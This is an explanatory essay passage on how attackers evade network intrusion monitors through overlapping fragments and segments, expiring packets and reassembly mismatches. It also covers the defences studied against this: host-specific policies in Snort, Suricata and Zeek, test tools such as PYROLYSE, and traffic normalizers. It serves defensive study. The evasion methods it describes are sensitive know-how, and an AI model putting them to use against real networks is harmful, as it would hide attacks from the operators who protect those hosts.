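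The standards did little to make hosts handle overlapping data the same way. Ptacek and Newsham interpreted the IP standard as favouring new data in a forward overlap, but Aubard and colleagues note that neither the IPv4 nor the TCP standard specifies how to handle conflicting data. The IPv6 standard has banned overlapping fragments since 2017.

The host's acknowledgement does not show which data it read either, since the host acknowledges 1006 whether bytes 1000 to 1005 spell "ATTACK" or "AT00CK". This supports Ptacek and Newsham's claim much more strongly than the failed fragment tests do, because even a monitor with faultless software could capture every packet in both directions and still be unable to determine what the host had read.

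### Packets that do not reach the host

Every IPv4 packet has a "time to live", a number that limits how many routers it can pass through. Each router reduces the number by one and discards the packet if the number reaches zero. If there are routers between the monitor and the host, a packet's number may be high enough for it to reach the monitor but not the host.

Suppose three routers sit between the attacker and the monitor, and two more between the monitor and the host. A packet sent with a time-to-live (TTL) of 4 has 1 left when it passes the monitor, and the next router discards it before it reaches the host. The packet is otherwise valid, so the monitor can't determine that it will be dropped without the number of routers between the monitor and the host.

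An attacker can insert text that only the monitor receives. In a simplified version of an example from Handley and colleagues, the attacker sends the letters of "nice" in packets that expire after passing the monitor, and the letters of "root" in packets that reach the host. Both words occupy the same four byte positions in the stream. The host receives only "root", but the monitor receives both words and has to choose between two letters at each position. Even if the monitor follows the host's rules for resolving overlaps exactly, it can choose wrongly, because the host received no overlap.

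The monitor could try to follow every possible reading, which Handley and colleagues call bifurcating analysis. Two choices at each of four positions give 2⁴ = 16 readings, including "rice" and "noot". Thirty positions give more than a billion, and the attacker needs only 60 one-letter packets to create them. The method works when the number of possibilities stays small however many packets arrive, which is why Bro could use it for Telnet's delete characters.

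Packet size can also cause the monitor and the host to rebuild different data. If a link beyond the monitor has a smaller MTU, a large packet with the Don't Fragment flag may pass the monitor but never reach the host.

A monitor on the same part of the network as the host avoids the problem of expiring packets, since there are no routers between them. But an organisation would then need a monitor for each part of its network. A monitor that watches many hosts from a central point needs an accurate map of the routes to all of them. A device in the traffic's path can instead change the packets before forwarding them.

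### Does odd traffic give the attacker away?

An attacker who uses these methods has to send unusual packets, so a monitor might detect the attempt even if it could not tell what the host had read. The SANS Internet Storm Center suggests that operators could report or drop all overlapping fragments, because normal traffic should not contain any. Ptacek (1998), in a mailing-list message titled *Important Comments re: Intrusion Detection*, made the narrower claim that properly working network software never produces overlapping fragments with conflicting data.

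Handley and colleagues reply, first, that an alert about strange packets is less precise than one about a known attack, since the operator learns only that an attack may be in progress. Ptacek and Newsham had already accepted this limitation but thought a vague warning was better than none. That seems right, provided the warnings are rare enough for someone to investigate them.

The other reply is that these conflicts may not be rare. Legitimate traffic contains a noticeable amount of strange but harmless material, including retransmissions and overlapping fragments whose data conflicts. In *Few questions*, a reply on Bro's mailing list, Paxson reported that inconsistent TCP retransmissions appeared on busy links because various things were broken, so they were not a useful sign of an attack. Paxson based this on years of experience with Bro at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory and elsewhere,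 and added that traffic on a local network is much more uniform and better behaved.

These views conflict less than they appear to. Ptacek described what correct software produces, while Paxson described the traffic on a large network, which includes the output of faulty software. Ptacek and the Storm Center also discussed IP fragments, whereas Paxson's message concerned TCP. How useful the alerts are therefore depends partly on where the monitor is and which kind of oddity it reports.

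Harmless irregularities can burden operators even when they are very rare. The laboratory handled 600,000 connections a day, so an accidental conflict in one of every 10,000 would have produced 60 false warnings daily. On a small network of well-maintained machines, the same warning might be rare enough to deserve attention.

Overlaps can also mislead an analyst after the monitor has raised a correct alert. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes an analyst who opens the recorded packets in a separate program to check an alert. If that program resolves overlaps differently from the host, the analyst may see harmless text and dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

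### Product tests in 2012

Cheng and colleagues tested the open-source monitor Snort and two commercial systems, a FortiGate and a ZyXEL, whose individual results they reported anonymously. They used Fragroute, a free tool for altering packets in transit, to disguise a known attack on the Sendmail mail server in 20 ways. A successful attack sent an email to the victim's administrator account, so they could compare the email from each disguised attack with the one from the undisguised attack to check that the disguised attack still worked.

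All three products detected the attack in 18 of the 20 tests, including those with fragmented packets, overlapping fragments, bad checksums and packets that expired before reaching the victim. In 1998, no product had found an attack in fragments. Snort tracked each connection and ignored invalid packets. The commercial products rewrote the traffic, for example by setting every packet's time to live to 64.

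The two exceptions both involved TCP segments, one with overlaps and one without. Cheng and colleagues attributed both to the small size of the segments rather than to the overlap. They modified Snort to print the text it was searching. With 3-byte segments, Snort searched a reassembled block of 484 bytes and found all four pieces of text that the signature required. With 2-byte segments, the block was only 269 bytes long and ended before the last two pieces. They had already removed Snort's limits on how much data it could hold for reassembly, so a lack of queue space does not explain the failure. This was what Handley and colleagues call incomplete analysis, which better software could fix.

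The good results with overlaps are harder to generalise. The Fragroute tests used one attack on one mail server, so they could not show whether the products would have reassembled the data in the same way as hosts with other reassembly policies. According to *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), operating systems have also changed their policies since researchers compiled the rules that Snort and Suricata use, so both monitors are open to insertion and evasion when they protect newer hosts.

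## Can a monitor copy the reassembly rules of every machine it protects?

When hosts resolve overlaps differently, a monitor can still rebuild the right data by applying the destination host's rule. Snort and Suricata both offer this. In recent tests, the method did well when two TCP segments overlapped, less well when two IP fragments did, and often failed when three pieces were involved. The method also requires an administrator to know what software runs at every address on the network.

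### Profiles of individual hosts

In 2003, Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson proposed a way to collect this information, called Active Mapping. A separate program sends test packets to each host ahead of time and works out from the replies how the host treats ambiguous cases. It also records the layout of the network, such as how many routers are between the monitor and the host. When an ambiguous packet arrives, the monitor looks up the profile of its destination. If the profile shows that the host keeps new data, the monitor would reassemble the pieces "00CK" and "ATTA" from the previous section as "ATTACK".

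Active Mapping supplies the facts about hosts and network layout that Handley and colleagues had pointed out better software alone cannot provide. It adds little work while the monitor is running and does not change the traffic. But a profile describes a host as it was when tested, so the mapping program has to run again whenever someone replaces or updates a machine.

Snort adopted host-specific rules soon afterwards. Roesch (2004), Snort's original author, announced a new module for IP fragments in a mailing-list message, *Frag3 in CVS HEAD*. The module uses "target-based" reassembly, which follows the rules of the machine a packet is addressed to. Judy Novak of Sourcefire, the company that then developed Snort, published a study of the rules for IPv4 fragments in 2005, and Novak and Steven Sturges published one for TCP segments in 2007. They tested every way two pieces can overlap. According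 to *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*, they found that operating systems handled overlapping IPv4 fragments in seven ways and overlapping TCP segments in six. Suricata's rules come from the same two studies. In both Snort and Suricata, the administrator lists the addresses on the network and assigns a policy to each.

Cisco's *IP Defragmentation Options*, part of the documentation from Snort's present owner, lists seven policies for IP fragments. The table shows which one it assigns to each system:

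| System on the host | Policy |
|---|---|
| Windows | Windows |
| Linux and OpenBSD | Linux |
| FreeBSD, IRIX, AIX and VAX/VMS | BSD |
| HP JetDirect (a print server) | BSD-right |
| SunOS | Solaris |
| HP-UX and Mac OS | First |
| Cisco IOS | Last |

"First" favours the original data and "Last" the later data. The list is old and gives one policy for all versions of Windows and one for all versions of Linux. It also groups OpenBSD with Linux, but Aubard and colleagues found that OpenBSD versions from 6.0 to 7.6 treated overlapping pairs as FreeBSD does.

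A host's policy can cover more than overlaps. In 2006, someone published a way to evade Snort that relied on the host's timeout for incomplete packets. In Sourcefire's reply, *Re: Verified evasion in Snort*, mwatchinski (2006) pointed out that the new module let an administrator set this timeout for each address, along with rules for overlaps and for packets that expire on the way. Sourcefire's patent on the method, *Device, system and method for analysis of fragments in a fragment train*, says that a monitor with information about the system it is protecting can also avoid irrelevant alerts, such as a warning about an attack on Windows when the target runs Unix.

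### Addresses that do not identify one machine

A monitor assigns these policies by IP address, but an address often does not belong to one machine for long. Many networks use the Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP), which lends addresses to machines for a limited time. An address might belong to a Windows laptop in the morning and a Linux laptop in the afternoon. A monitor with a fixed table would then apply the wrong rules to the second laptop, even if it implemented every policy perfectly. Network address translation (NAT) lets many machines share one address, and if they run different operating systems, no single policy is right for all of them.

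Estrada (2011), in *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network*, encountered both problems at the University of Tokyo. The study analysed 4.7 terabytes of traffic recorded at the university's main internet link during one night in July 2009, in 50 periods of about ten minutes each. Except during bursts of traffic, between 3,200 and 7,400 of the university's addresses appeared in each period. Estrada could not find out how many machines those addresses represented, because the university had no estimate of the total number of hosts on its network.

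Snort could read a table with a policy for every local host and a general policy for the rest. Estrada judged this table "an unmanageable solution" for a large network with DHCP and NAT, and ran Snort with the Windows policy for every address. Estrada was an experienced user but did not test this judgement by building such a table and counting its errors. Still, nobody had counted the machines on the network, so it is hard to see how anyone could have filled in the table.

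According to Cisco's *IP Fragmentation Exploits*, a passive Snort installation can automatically choose the policy for fragments based on the information it has about the destination's operating system. Aubard and colleagues suggest identifying operating systems by fingerprinting, which infers them from small peculiarities in a machine's packets. Because several systems may share an address, they also suggest considering a policy for each connection instead of each address. They had not yet tested how well this would work.

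To copy a machine's reassembly rules, a monitor may need to know its firewall settings, memory and network card as well as its operating system. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* reports that OpenBSD and Solaris both reassembled IP fragments differently depending on whether their built-in firewalls were on. FreeBSD sets some of its limits according to the machine's memory, and with less than a gigabyte its results varied from one run to the next. Some network cards also handle TCP in place of the operating system, and one of the two tested usually rejected segments that arrived out of order, which none of the large operating systems did.

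### One rule with warnings

Zeek applies the same rules to every host. When TCP segments overlap, it always keeps the old data, as Windows does. Its predecessor Bro could once use Active Mapping, but according to Estrada, its developers no longer supported this by 2011. Administrators can instead turn on warnings for overlaps. Snort and Suricata offer such warnings in addition to their reassembly policies.

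This saves the work of keeping a table, but after a warning the analyst still has to find out what the host read. Aubard and colleagues recommend that the monitor record where the overlap began and ended and what each version contained, unless the organisation treats every conflicting overlap as an attack. They also advise against using the reassembled data for anything else, such as extracting the certificate from an encrypted connection, since the host may have received a different one.

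Estrada found few problems with fragments during most of the night in the recordings from the University of Tokyo, so such warnings would have been rare for most of that time. The exception was a burst of connection attempts from one outside address, which Estrada classed as a denial-of-service attack. In ten minutes of the burst, Bro recorded 2,615 cases of fragments that contradicted each other, 1,844 of which involved a single pair of machines. Snort reported 2,168 overlaps in the same period, and Estrada thought the difference probably came from how the two monitors were set up. An operator could hardly have missed such a burst. The result applies only to IP fragments. Estrada did not analyze conflicting TCP retransmissions, which Paxson had found to be common on busy links.

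### Nine ways for two pieces to overlap

Novak and Sturges drew up their list of overlaps by hand. To be sure that no case was missing, Aubard and colleagues used a system that James Allen published in 1983 for describing how two intervals of time relate. In four of its 13 relations, the intervals are separated by a gap or just touch, and either can come first. In the other nine, they overlap.

Two overlapping pieces can be arranged in nine ways. The new piece can start before the old one, at the same byte or after it, and it can end before the old one, at the same byte or after it, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The table shows which data FreeBSD and Linux keep in each case when TCP segments overlap.

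| | New piece ends first | Both end at the same byte | New piece ends last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New piece starts first** | New | New | New |
| **Both start at the same byte** | Old | Old | FreeBSD: old; Linux: new |
| **New piece starts last** | Old | Old | Old |

FreeBSD keeps the new data only if the new piece starts first. Linux also keeps it if the two pieces start together and the new one is longer. Windows keeps the old data in all nine cases. By this count, Ptacek and Newsham tested two of the nine overlaps in 1998. Shankar and Paxson tested three for IPv4 and two for TCP.

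Aubard and colleagues tested Windows 10 and 11, two versions of Debian Linux, three versions each of FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and Solaris 11.2 to 11.4. They sent overlapping pieces to a service that returns whatever it receives, so the reply showed which data the host had kept. They chose the text so that the checksum would be correct whichever piece the host kept. For the monitors (Suricata 7.0.4, Snort 3.1.83 and Zeek 6.2.0), they wrote a signature for each possible text and noted which signatures triggered an alert.

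The results for IPv4 depended on whether the team tested each overlap separately or put them all in one long series of fragments, as Novak had done in 2005. In the long series, Windows and Linux ignored every overlap, a change from Novak's results. In the separate tests, the systems accepted most overlaps. They all handled seven of the nine types the same way, ignoring one of them. They disagreed only when each fragment extended beyond the other at one end. Windows and Linux ignored these overlaps, Solaris kept the old data, and FreeBSD kept whichever fragment started first. Aubard and colleagues argue that monitors should copy the results of the separate tests, because neighbouring fragments do not influence them.

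They then compared each monitor with each family of operating systems, setting Snort and Suricata to the matching policy. The table gives the number of mismatches for each protocol.

| Protocol | Suricata | Snort | Zeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | 8 (22%) | 4 (11%) | 9 (25%) |
| IPv6 | 9 (25%) | 6 (17%) | 28 (78%) |
| TCP | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 11 (31%) |

Each percentage is a share of 36 combinations, from nine types of overlap on four families of systems: Windows, Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD together with OpenBSD. Zeek's figure for TCP, for example, is 11 mismatches out of 36, or 31%. Zeek always keeps old data, so it matches Windows on all nine overlaps. It differs from FreeBSD on the three overlaps in the top row of the earlier table, from Linux on those three and one more, and from Solaris on four.

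The percentages do not measure how much traffic a monitor misreads or how many attacks succeed. An attacker who knows what the host and the monitor run needs only one mismatch between them, so 3% does not guarantee safety for a Solaris host, where the single mismatch for Snort and Suricata occurs. Both monitors handled every pair of TCP segments correctly for the other three families. Snort's four IPv4 errors all concerned Windows and Linux hosts and allowed only insertion, so they could cause false alarms but not hide an attack from Snort.

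These tests support host-specific policies, at least for TCP, where Snort and Suricata made one error each and Zeek made 11. However, these are best-case results, because the researchers knew exactly which system they were testing and chose the policy to match. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* assumes that administrators of real networks with many hosts will more often leave the default policy in place. Snort's default for IP fragments is its Linux policy. In a larger set of tests, that policy disagreed with the latest versions of Debian, a Linux system, in 66% of the IPv4 cases.

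### Why rules for two pieces do not settle three

When a new piece arrives, Snort and Suricata compare it with each stored piece in turn and apply the rule for that pair, however many pieces overlap. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* describes PYROLYSE, an open-source tool built to test whether hosts do the same.

Three pieces form three pairs, and each pair can stand in any of Allen's 13 relations, which gives 13³ = 2,197 combinations. Most of these are impossible. For example, if the first piece lies before the second and the second before the third, the first cannot lie after the third. PYROLYSE discards the impossible combinations, which leaves 409 arrangements, a few of them without overlap. Four pieces would give 23,917 arrangements, and the researchers stopped at three.

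They repeated the tests with extra pieces placed before or after the overlapping ones and sent earlier or later, because real traffic rarely consists of an overlap alone. They used 11 such settings for TCP and 42 for IP. IP required more because they also had to decide which fragment to mark as the last when several ended at the same byte. They tested large operating systems, small network stacks (the software that handles a machine's network protocols) for embedded devices, two network cards and the three monitors.

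The researchers found 15 different behaviours among 18 stacks for IPv4, 14 among 20 for IPv6, and 14 among 23 for TCP. Some of these stacks are older and newer versions of the same operating system, which the researchers counted separately if their behaviour had changed in any protocol. The counts therefore slightly overstate the variety on a network of up-to-date machines, but many networks contain old versions. Five of the six operating system families had changed at least one policy within ten years. Between Debian 8 and Debian 9, only 44% of the IPv4 results stayed the same.

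The next table shows how Suricata and Snort handled TCP when their policies matched the host. The two-piece test had 13 arrangements, including the four without an overlap.

| Host | Mismatches with two pieces (of 13) | Suricata's mismatches with three pieces (of 409) | Snort's mismatches with three pieces (of 409) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | 0 for both | 12 | 0 |
| Debian 12 | 0 for both | 21 | 15 |
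| Solaris 11.4 | 1 for each | 40 | 36 |
| OpenBSD 7.6 | 0 for both | 30 | 42 |

Two monitors that made no errors with pairs on Debian and OpenBSD thus made dozens with triples. Rules for pairs are sufficient for Windows because it always keeps the first data to arrive, so the result at each byte depends only on the order of arrival, however many pieces overlap. The other systems use rules that depend on where the pieces start and end, and a host can change those boundaries while it is still reassembling.

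This happens, for example, when a host merges segments. The TCP code in Linux 6.1, the version in Debian 12, appears to join neighbouring segments in storage to save memory. Suppose a host has received "AT" at bytes 1000 and 1001 and "00" at bytes 1002 and 1003. Then "TACK" arrives, covering bytes 1002 to 1005.

| | What the host compares with "TACK" | Relation | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
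| Without merging | "00", from 1002 to 1003 | Both start together, and the new piece is longer | New data | ATTACK |
| With merging | "AT00", from 1000 to 1003 | The new piece starts last and ends last | Old data | AT00CK |

The host follows the same rules for pairs in both rows, and merging changes only which pair it compares. A test with two overlapping pieces cannot reveal this, because there is no third piece to merge. Debian's results confirm this, since none of those for pairs of TCP segments changed between versions 8 and 9, but some of those for three segments did.

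Trimming has a similar effect. When a new piece overlaps two stored ones, some stacks trim it after the first comparison and compare only the remainder with the second. Others compare the original piece with both before trimming it.

A host that ignores an overlap between IP fragments might discard every fragment of the packet, only the two that conflict, only the older one, or only the newer one. In a test with two fragments, these can all look the same from outside because the host doesn't reply. With a third fragment, the host may have enough data left to complete the packet under some of these behaviors but not others.

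The researchers tried to predict how each stack handles three pieces by combining its rules for pairs with different assumptions about merging, trimming and ignoring. They wrote 12 such procedures for IP and six for TCP, and counted a success if any one of them reproduced everything a stack did. They succeeded for 6 of 18 stacks in IPv4, 10 of 20 in IPv6 and 9 of 23 in TCP, or 25 of 61 in total, counting a stack once for each protocol. Some of the successes were easy, such as the four IPv6 stacks that ignored every test.

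A monitor could instead store the observed result for all 409 arrangements on every system, but that would still not cover overlaps of four pieces. The researchers recommend that monitors with host-specific policies keep using them for pairs and raise an alert as soon as more than two pieces overlap. For these harder cases, the monitors would return to something like Zeek's approach. This would work well if such overlaps were rare in legitimate traffic, but the latest study the researchers knew of on this question was from 2008.

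### Faults in the software itself

PYROLYSE also found eight errors, in which a stack did something that would be wrong under any policy. The most serious were in monitors. With some arrangements of IP fragments, Suricata miscalculated the packet's length and stopped processing the fragments too early. This left a gap in the rebuilt packet where Suricata could not detect any signature, whichever policy the administrator had chosen. Snort had a similar fault with three fragments. When it calculated how much to trim from the newest one, the result of one comparison overwrote the result of another. In a third error, Suricata included data from beyond a gap in a TCP stream.

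OpenBSD's error came from a 2018 attempt to improve security. An attacker could overload its firewall by making it repeatedly search a long list of fragments to check whether a packet was complete, so the developers made it keep a running count of the holes instead. In 14 of the arrangements with three fragments, the new code declared the packet complete before processing the last one, and so cut the packet short. Clark's method from 1982 avoids this mistake by treating everything up to infinity as missing until the last fragment arrives.

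By August 2025, when *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* appeared, the developers had fixed three of the eight errors completely and two in part:

| Software | Error | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suricata | Gaps in rebuilt IP packets | Partly fixed from version 7.0.5 |
| Suricata | Data from beyond a gap in a TCP stream | Partly fixed |
| Suricata | Repeated text in the log of TCP data | Fixed in version 7.0.7 |
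| Snort | Gaps in rebuilt IP packets | Not fixed |
| OpenBSD | IPv4 packets cut short | Fixed |
| OpenBSD | Some TCP connections not closed | Fixed |
| lwIP (for embedded devices) | Some TCP connections not closed | Not fixed |
| mirage-tcpip (for single-purpose systems) | Some TCP connections not closed | Under investigation |

The researchers had reported Snort's error to its developers in November 2023 and received no reply. Suricata's developers also corrected their default policy for IP fragments. Zeek's developers acknowledged the first set of mismatches, but none of the three projects answered the later reports on the extra test settings and on triples.

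### Other ways to search for mismatches

PYROLYSE tests every arrangement of a given size, so if it finds no mismatch, none exists at that size in the settings tested. However, it only looks for mismatches caused by overlaps, and a monitor and a host can disagree for many other reasons. Other tools look for more kinds of mismatch but search less completely.

Some tools start from existing traffic. *A Tool for Offline and Live Testing of Evasion Resilience* (Juan, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that takes a recording of network traffic and produces variants with different ambiguities. The tester then checks whether a monitor still handles each variant correctly.

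Fuzzing automates the choice of variants. A fuzzer repeatedly changes its input, usually building on the inputs that gave interesting results. Geneva, a 2019 tool built to study internet censorship, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful variants and recombines them. It found no working method that used overlaps. StateDiver (2022), which developed from Geneva, looked for sequences that Suricata or Snort would process differently from a host, and found one complicated method that combined IP fragments with TCP segments. Aubard and colleagues suspect that both tools neglected overlaps because other methods worked and the search continued with those. Some of the tested systems may also have shared a reassembly policy, leaving no mismatch to find. A fuzzer's failure to find a mismatch is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

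Symbolic execution derives test packets from a program's code instead of guessing them. The tool runs the code with unknown values in place of real packets, records the conditions for taking each branch, and solves them to find a packet that leads to a particular outcome, such as acceptance. SymTCP (2020) used this method to find TCP packets that a monitor and a host would process differently, including an overlap that defeated Zeek 2.6. But it could not model how a later segment changes data that a host has already stored, so it could not cover every overlap. A successor, Themis (2021), compared several TCP implementations and found no mismatch in overlaps, probably because all of them were versions of Linux. These tools also need access to the software's internals, and adapting them to another operating system takes considerable work. PYROLYSE needs only the replies or the alerts, so it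 could test network cards and closed systems such as Windows.

For a defender, the methods complement each other. Fuzzing and symbolic execution can find a type of mismatch that nobody had thought to list. Once the type is known, a complete test shows how far it extends, and repeating the test after each update shows whether a host's behaviour has changed.

### The ban on overlapping IPv6 fragments

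Monitors would not need profiles if every host followed the same reassembly rule. IPv6 was supposed to provide such a rule for fragments. RFC 5722 amended the standard in 2009 to prohibit overlaps, and the main standard, RFC 8200, has included the prohibition since 2017. A host that receives overlapping fragments must discard every fragment of the packet.

Hosts have followed the rule only in part. When Aubard and colleagues tested one overlap at a time, all four families of operating systems still rebuilt packets from at least six of the nine types of overlap. In the larger set of tests in *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*, every operating system except Solaris ignored about 80% of the cases, which is closer to the standard but does not meet it. Only four small stacks ignored every case, and most of the stacks for embedded devices do not reassemble IPv6 fragments at all. In 2023, Di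 Paolo and colleagues had similarly found that none of the Linux, Windows and BSD systems they tested complied.

Some hosts comply and discard overlapping fragments while others accept them, so the monitor still faces the tradeoff between insertion and evasion. Zeek always keeps the oldest IPv6 data, which is the main reason for its 78% mismatch rate. Snort and Suricata treat IPv6 fragments exactly as they treat IPv4 fragments, but FreeBSD treats the two differently.

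The prohibition makes a warning about overlapping IPv6 fragments more informative, since a sender that follows the standard has no reason to produce them. IPv4 and TCP have no such rule. Aubard and colleagues recommend that operating systems adopt a common policy for both, such as always keeping the original data, and expect the differences between systems to disappear slowly as new versions replace old ones. Experience with IPv6 suggests that this would take a long time even if the standards required a common policy.

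## Can the traffic be rewritten so that only one reading remains?

A device in the traffic's path can remove conflicts between packets before they reach the monitor or the host. Both machines then receive the same data, so the monitor no longer has to match the host's reassembly policy. Handley and colleagues call this device a normalizer. It sits where an organisation's network meets the internet, and the monitor reads a copy of the traffic on the normalizer's inner side. Unlike a firewall, which occupies a similar place but controls which connections are allowed, a normalizer lets connections through and changes any packet that different hosts might interpret differently.

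A group at the University of Michigan developed the same idea at about the same time and called it a protocol scrubber. *Protocol Scrubbing* (Watson, Smart and colleagues, 2004) describes one for TCP.

The normalizer and the scrubber can turn the same packets into different text. In the earlier example, "00CK" arrives first, starting at byte 1002, and "ATTA" follows, starting at byte 1000. A normalizer that keeps the first copy of every byte changes "ATTA" to "AT00", so the monitor and the host both read "AT00CK". The scrubber discards data that arrives after a gap, so it drops "00CK" because bytes 1000 and 1001 are still missing, then forwards "ATTA". When the sender transmits "00CK" again, the scrubber keeps the "TA" it has already forwarded and adds only "CK" to the stream, so both machines read "ATTACK". The normalizer breaks the attack and the scrubber lets it through, but neither lets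 the host receive an attack that the monitor cannot read.

### Going through the headers

A normalizer designed only around known attacks would miss undiscovered ones. Handley and colleagues therefore went through each protocol's header field by field, considering what values each field can hold, how an attacker could exploit them, how a normalizer could prevent this, and how that would affect legitimate traffic.

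They found 73 possible normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, nine for ICMP (which carries error and diagnostic messages) and two for UDP (a simpler alternative to TCP without guaranteed delivery). Their program, norm, performed 54 of them.

Many of the 73 normalizations deal with packets that violate the standards. Norm drops some of these packets, such as one whose stated header length exceeds the length of the whole packet. It repairs others. For example, one bit in the IP header must be 0, and some machines may discard a packet in which it is 1, so norm resets the bit and forwards the packet. If a future standard gives the bit a meaning, connections that use it will lose the new feature but will still work.

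Norm can also remove data from the packet that opens a TCP connection, since some hosts accept such data and others may mishandle it. The receiving host does not acknowledge the removed data, so the sender retransmits it once the connection is open.

Handley and colleagues recommend normalizing a field even when they know of no attack that uses it. They would, for example, set the padding after the options in an IP header to zero, although hosts ignore it. They argue that ambiguities are so subtle that a designer can overlook an attack, and that removing the attacker's choices may block it anyway. This is a good reason to change a field that has no other use, but a weaker one when legitimate programs rely on the field. Handley and colleagues leave the decision about those fields to each organisation.

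### Fragments

The normalizer removes conflicts between overlapping fragments by reassembling each packet before forwarding it. If the packet is too large for the next link, the normalizer splits it again without overlaps. The host then receives only one version of each byte, so differences in how operating systems resolve overlaps no longer matter, even when three or more of the original fragments overlapped.

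The IP standard allows routers to reassemble fragmented packets, although they normally don't. Handley and colleagues therefore conclude that reassembly by a normalizer does not interfere with legitimate communication. Its main drawback is the memory needed to hold incomplete packets.

They also recommend discarding any packet that has the Don't Fragment flag set and an offset above zero. They classify it as malformed because it is a fragment of a packet that nobody was allowed to fragment, and they expect no harm from discarding it. But the documentation of DragonFly BSD, an operating system that includes the packet filter PF, warns that some systems send such fragments when they use NFS, a network file-sharing protocol. PF's normalizer rejects these fragments unless the administrator selects an option that clears the flag. Some multiplayer games also have connection problems when PF normalizes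 their traffic, but the documentation strongly recommends normalizing everything else.

### Packets that may not reach the host

An attacker can send a packet whose time to live runs out between the monitor and the host. The normalizer prevents this by raising any low time to live above the length of the longest path inside the organisation's network.

Handley and colleagues considered two ways to leave a packet's time-to-live (TTL) value unchanged. The monitor could measure the distance to every host, but this would take a lot of memory at many sites, and the measurements would be wrong whenever a route changed. It could also watch for the error messages that routers send when packets expire, but routers usually limit how many they send.

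Raising the time to live breaks traceroute, a program that finds the route to a host by sending packets that expire after one router, then two, and so on. Each router that discards an expired packet sends an error message back. If the normalizer raises the time to live, the packets no longer expire at the routers inside the network, so traceroute cannot find those routers. It also affects programs that look for the nearest member of a group by gradually extending the range of their packets, because every member behind the normalizer appears equally close.

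A more serious danger is a routing fault that sends packets around a loop passing through the normalizer. Routers normally discard looping packets when their time to live runs out. If the normalizer restores it on each pass, the packets can circulate forever and use up the network's capacity.

Cisco's *Inline Normalization Options* describes a different method, which the company's firewall uses on some interfaces. The firewall lowers each packet's time to live to the smallest value it has already recorded on that connection. If an attacker sends a decoy that expires before it reaches the host, later packets on the same connection will expire too, so the attacker cannot follow the decoy with the real text. The firewall never raises the time to live, so the protection against loops stays intact.

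An oversized packet with the Don't Fragment flag set may also pass the monitor without reaching the host. The normalizer clears the flag so a router can split the packet and forward it.

This interferes with how senders find the largest packet a path can carry. The router no longer returns an error message, so the sender keeps transmitting packets that are too large. The router must split each one, the receiving host must reassemble it, and the loss of one fragment makes the whole packet useless. Handley and colleagues thought these problems would be minor on many networks.

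### Retransmissions

A normalizer can keep retransmissions consistent by storing the sender's data until the host acknowledges it. If a later segment has different data for the same positions, the normalizer replaces that data with the stored copy.

In Handley and colleagues' example, the letters of "nice" expire before they reach the host, while the letters of "root" arrive. Keeping the first version at each position gives this result:

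| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | n | o | c | t |
| Later copy | r | i | o | e |
| Letter in both copies after normalization | n | o | c | t |

At position 1, the packet containing "n" expires on the way, and the packet that originally contained "r" reaches the host. The normalizer has changed that "r" to "n", so the host reads the same letter as the monitor. The same happens at the other positions, and both machines read "noct". The host never receives "root", so the monitor does not need to report it.

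The normalizer has to forward the corrected retransmission. The original packet expired before reaching the host, so without the retransmission the host would keep waiting for position 1 and the connection would stall.

Once all copies agree, the host's policy for overlapping segments does not affect the text. This remains true when many segments overlap, a case in which monitors that imitated each host's rules often failed.

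A correct TCP sender always retransmits the same data, so replacing the retransmission with the original doesn't damage its connection. Faulty software may send different data the second time and have it replaced with the first version, but its connection was already unreliable. Paxson's experience with busy links suggests that such mismatches will sometimes occur without an attack.

To maintain this consistency, the normalizer must keep a copy of all data that hosts have not yet acknowledged. A full proxy, which opens one connection to the sender and another to the host, also removes the ambiguity but has to manage both connections completely. Watson and colleagues reduced this work by leaving retransmissions and timing to the two endpoints. Their scrubber normally stores only data coming from outside, which it can soon discard because hosts on the same fast network acknowledge it quickly.

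### Following every reading in parallel

A passive monitor that followed every possible reading of the traffic would have 16 readings to track after four two-way choices and about 1.07 billion after thirty. Normalizing the traffic first leaves only one reading in either case.

Parallel analysis still works when one uncertain fact applies to the whole connection, as with Telnet's delete character, because further packets do not add more readings.

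The same method can deal with an ambiguity that, according to Handley and colleagues, a normalizer cannot remove. A TCP header can contain an "urgent pointer", which marks a position in the data as urgent. Some programs receive the urgent byte as part of the ordinary stream, while others receive it separately. If a sender transmits "robot" and marks the "b" as urgent, the receiving program may read either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its settings. The packet is valid either way, and nothing in it reveals the setting.

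Handley and colleagues thought this was probably not a serious problem in practice, because in every protocol they knew of, the setting stayed the same for the whole connection and the monitor would have only two readings to follow. The example shows that even when a normalizer ensures that two machines receive the same bytes, a program may interpret them differently from the monitor.

### Connections that are already open

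When a normalizer starts, it has no record of the connections that are already open. Administrators regularly restart these devices to change their settings or recover memory. An attacker might also be able to crash the device, or keep a connection open until the next restart.

The scrubber required every connection to begin with a TCP handshake, so restarting the scrubber cut off all connections in progress. Creating a record for every unfamiliar packet would avoid this, but an attacker could then fill the normalizer's memory with records of nonexistent connections.

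Handley and colleagues solve the problem by testing whether the host has a record of the connection. They assume machines inside the network can be trusted. If a packet from inside belongs to a connection the normalizer has no record of, the normalizer creates one. If such a packet comes from outside, the normalizer removes the data, reduces the sequence number by one and forwards the empty packet without keeping a record.

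For example, an outside machine might send "hf?" with sequence number 1014 on a connection that was open before the restart. The normalizer instead sends the host an empty packet numbered 1013. Because the host already has byte 1013, it replies that it expects byte 1014. The reply comes from inside the network, so the normalizer creates a record. The outside machine never receives an acknowledgement for "hf?" and sends it again, and this time the normalizer processes it as usual. If the connection does not exist, the host either rejects the packet or does not reply, and the normalizer uses no memory.

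This briefly delays legitimate connections. Watson and colleagues credit the method to the normalizer's designers and say it would keep scrubber restarts from disrupting the network.

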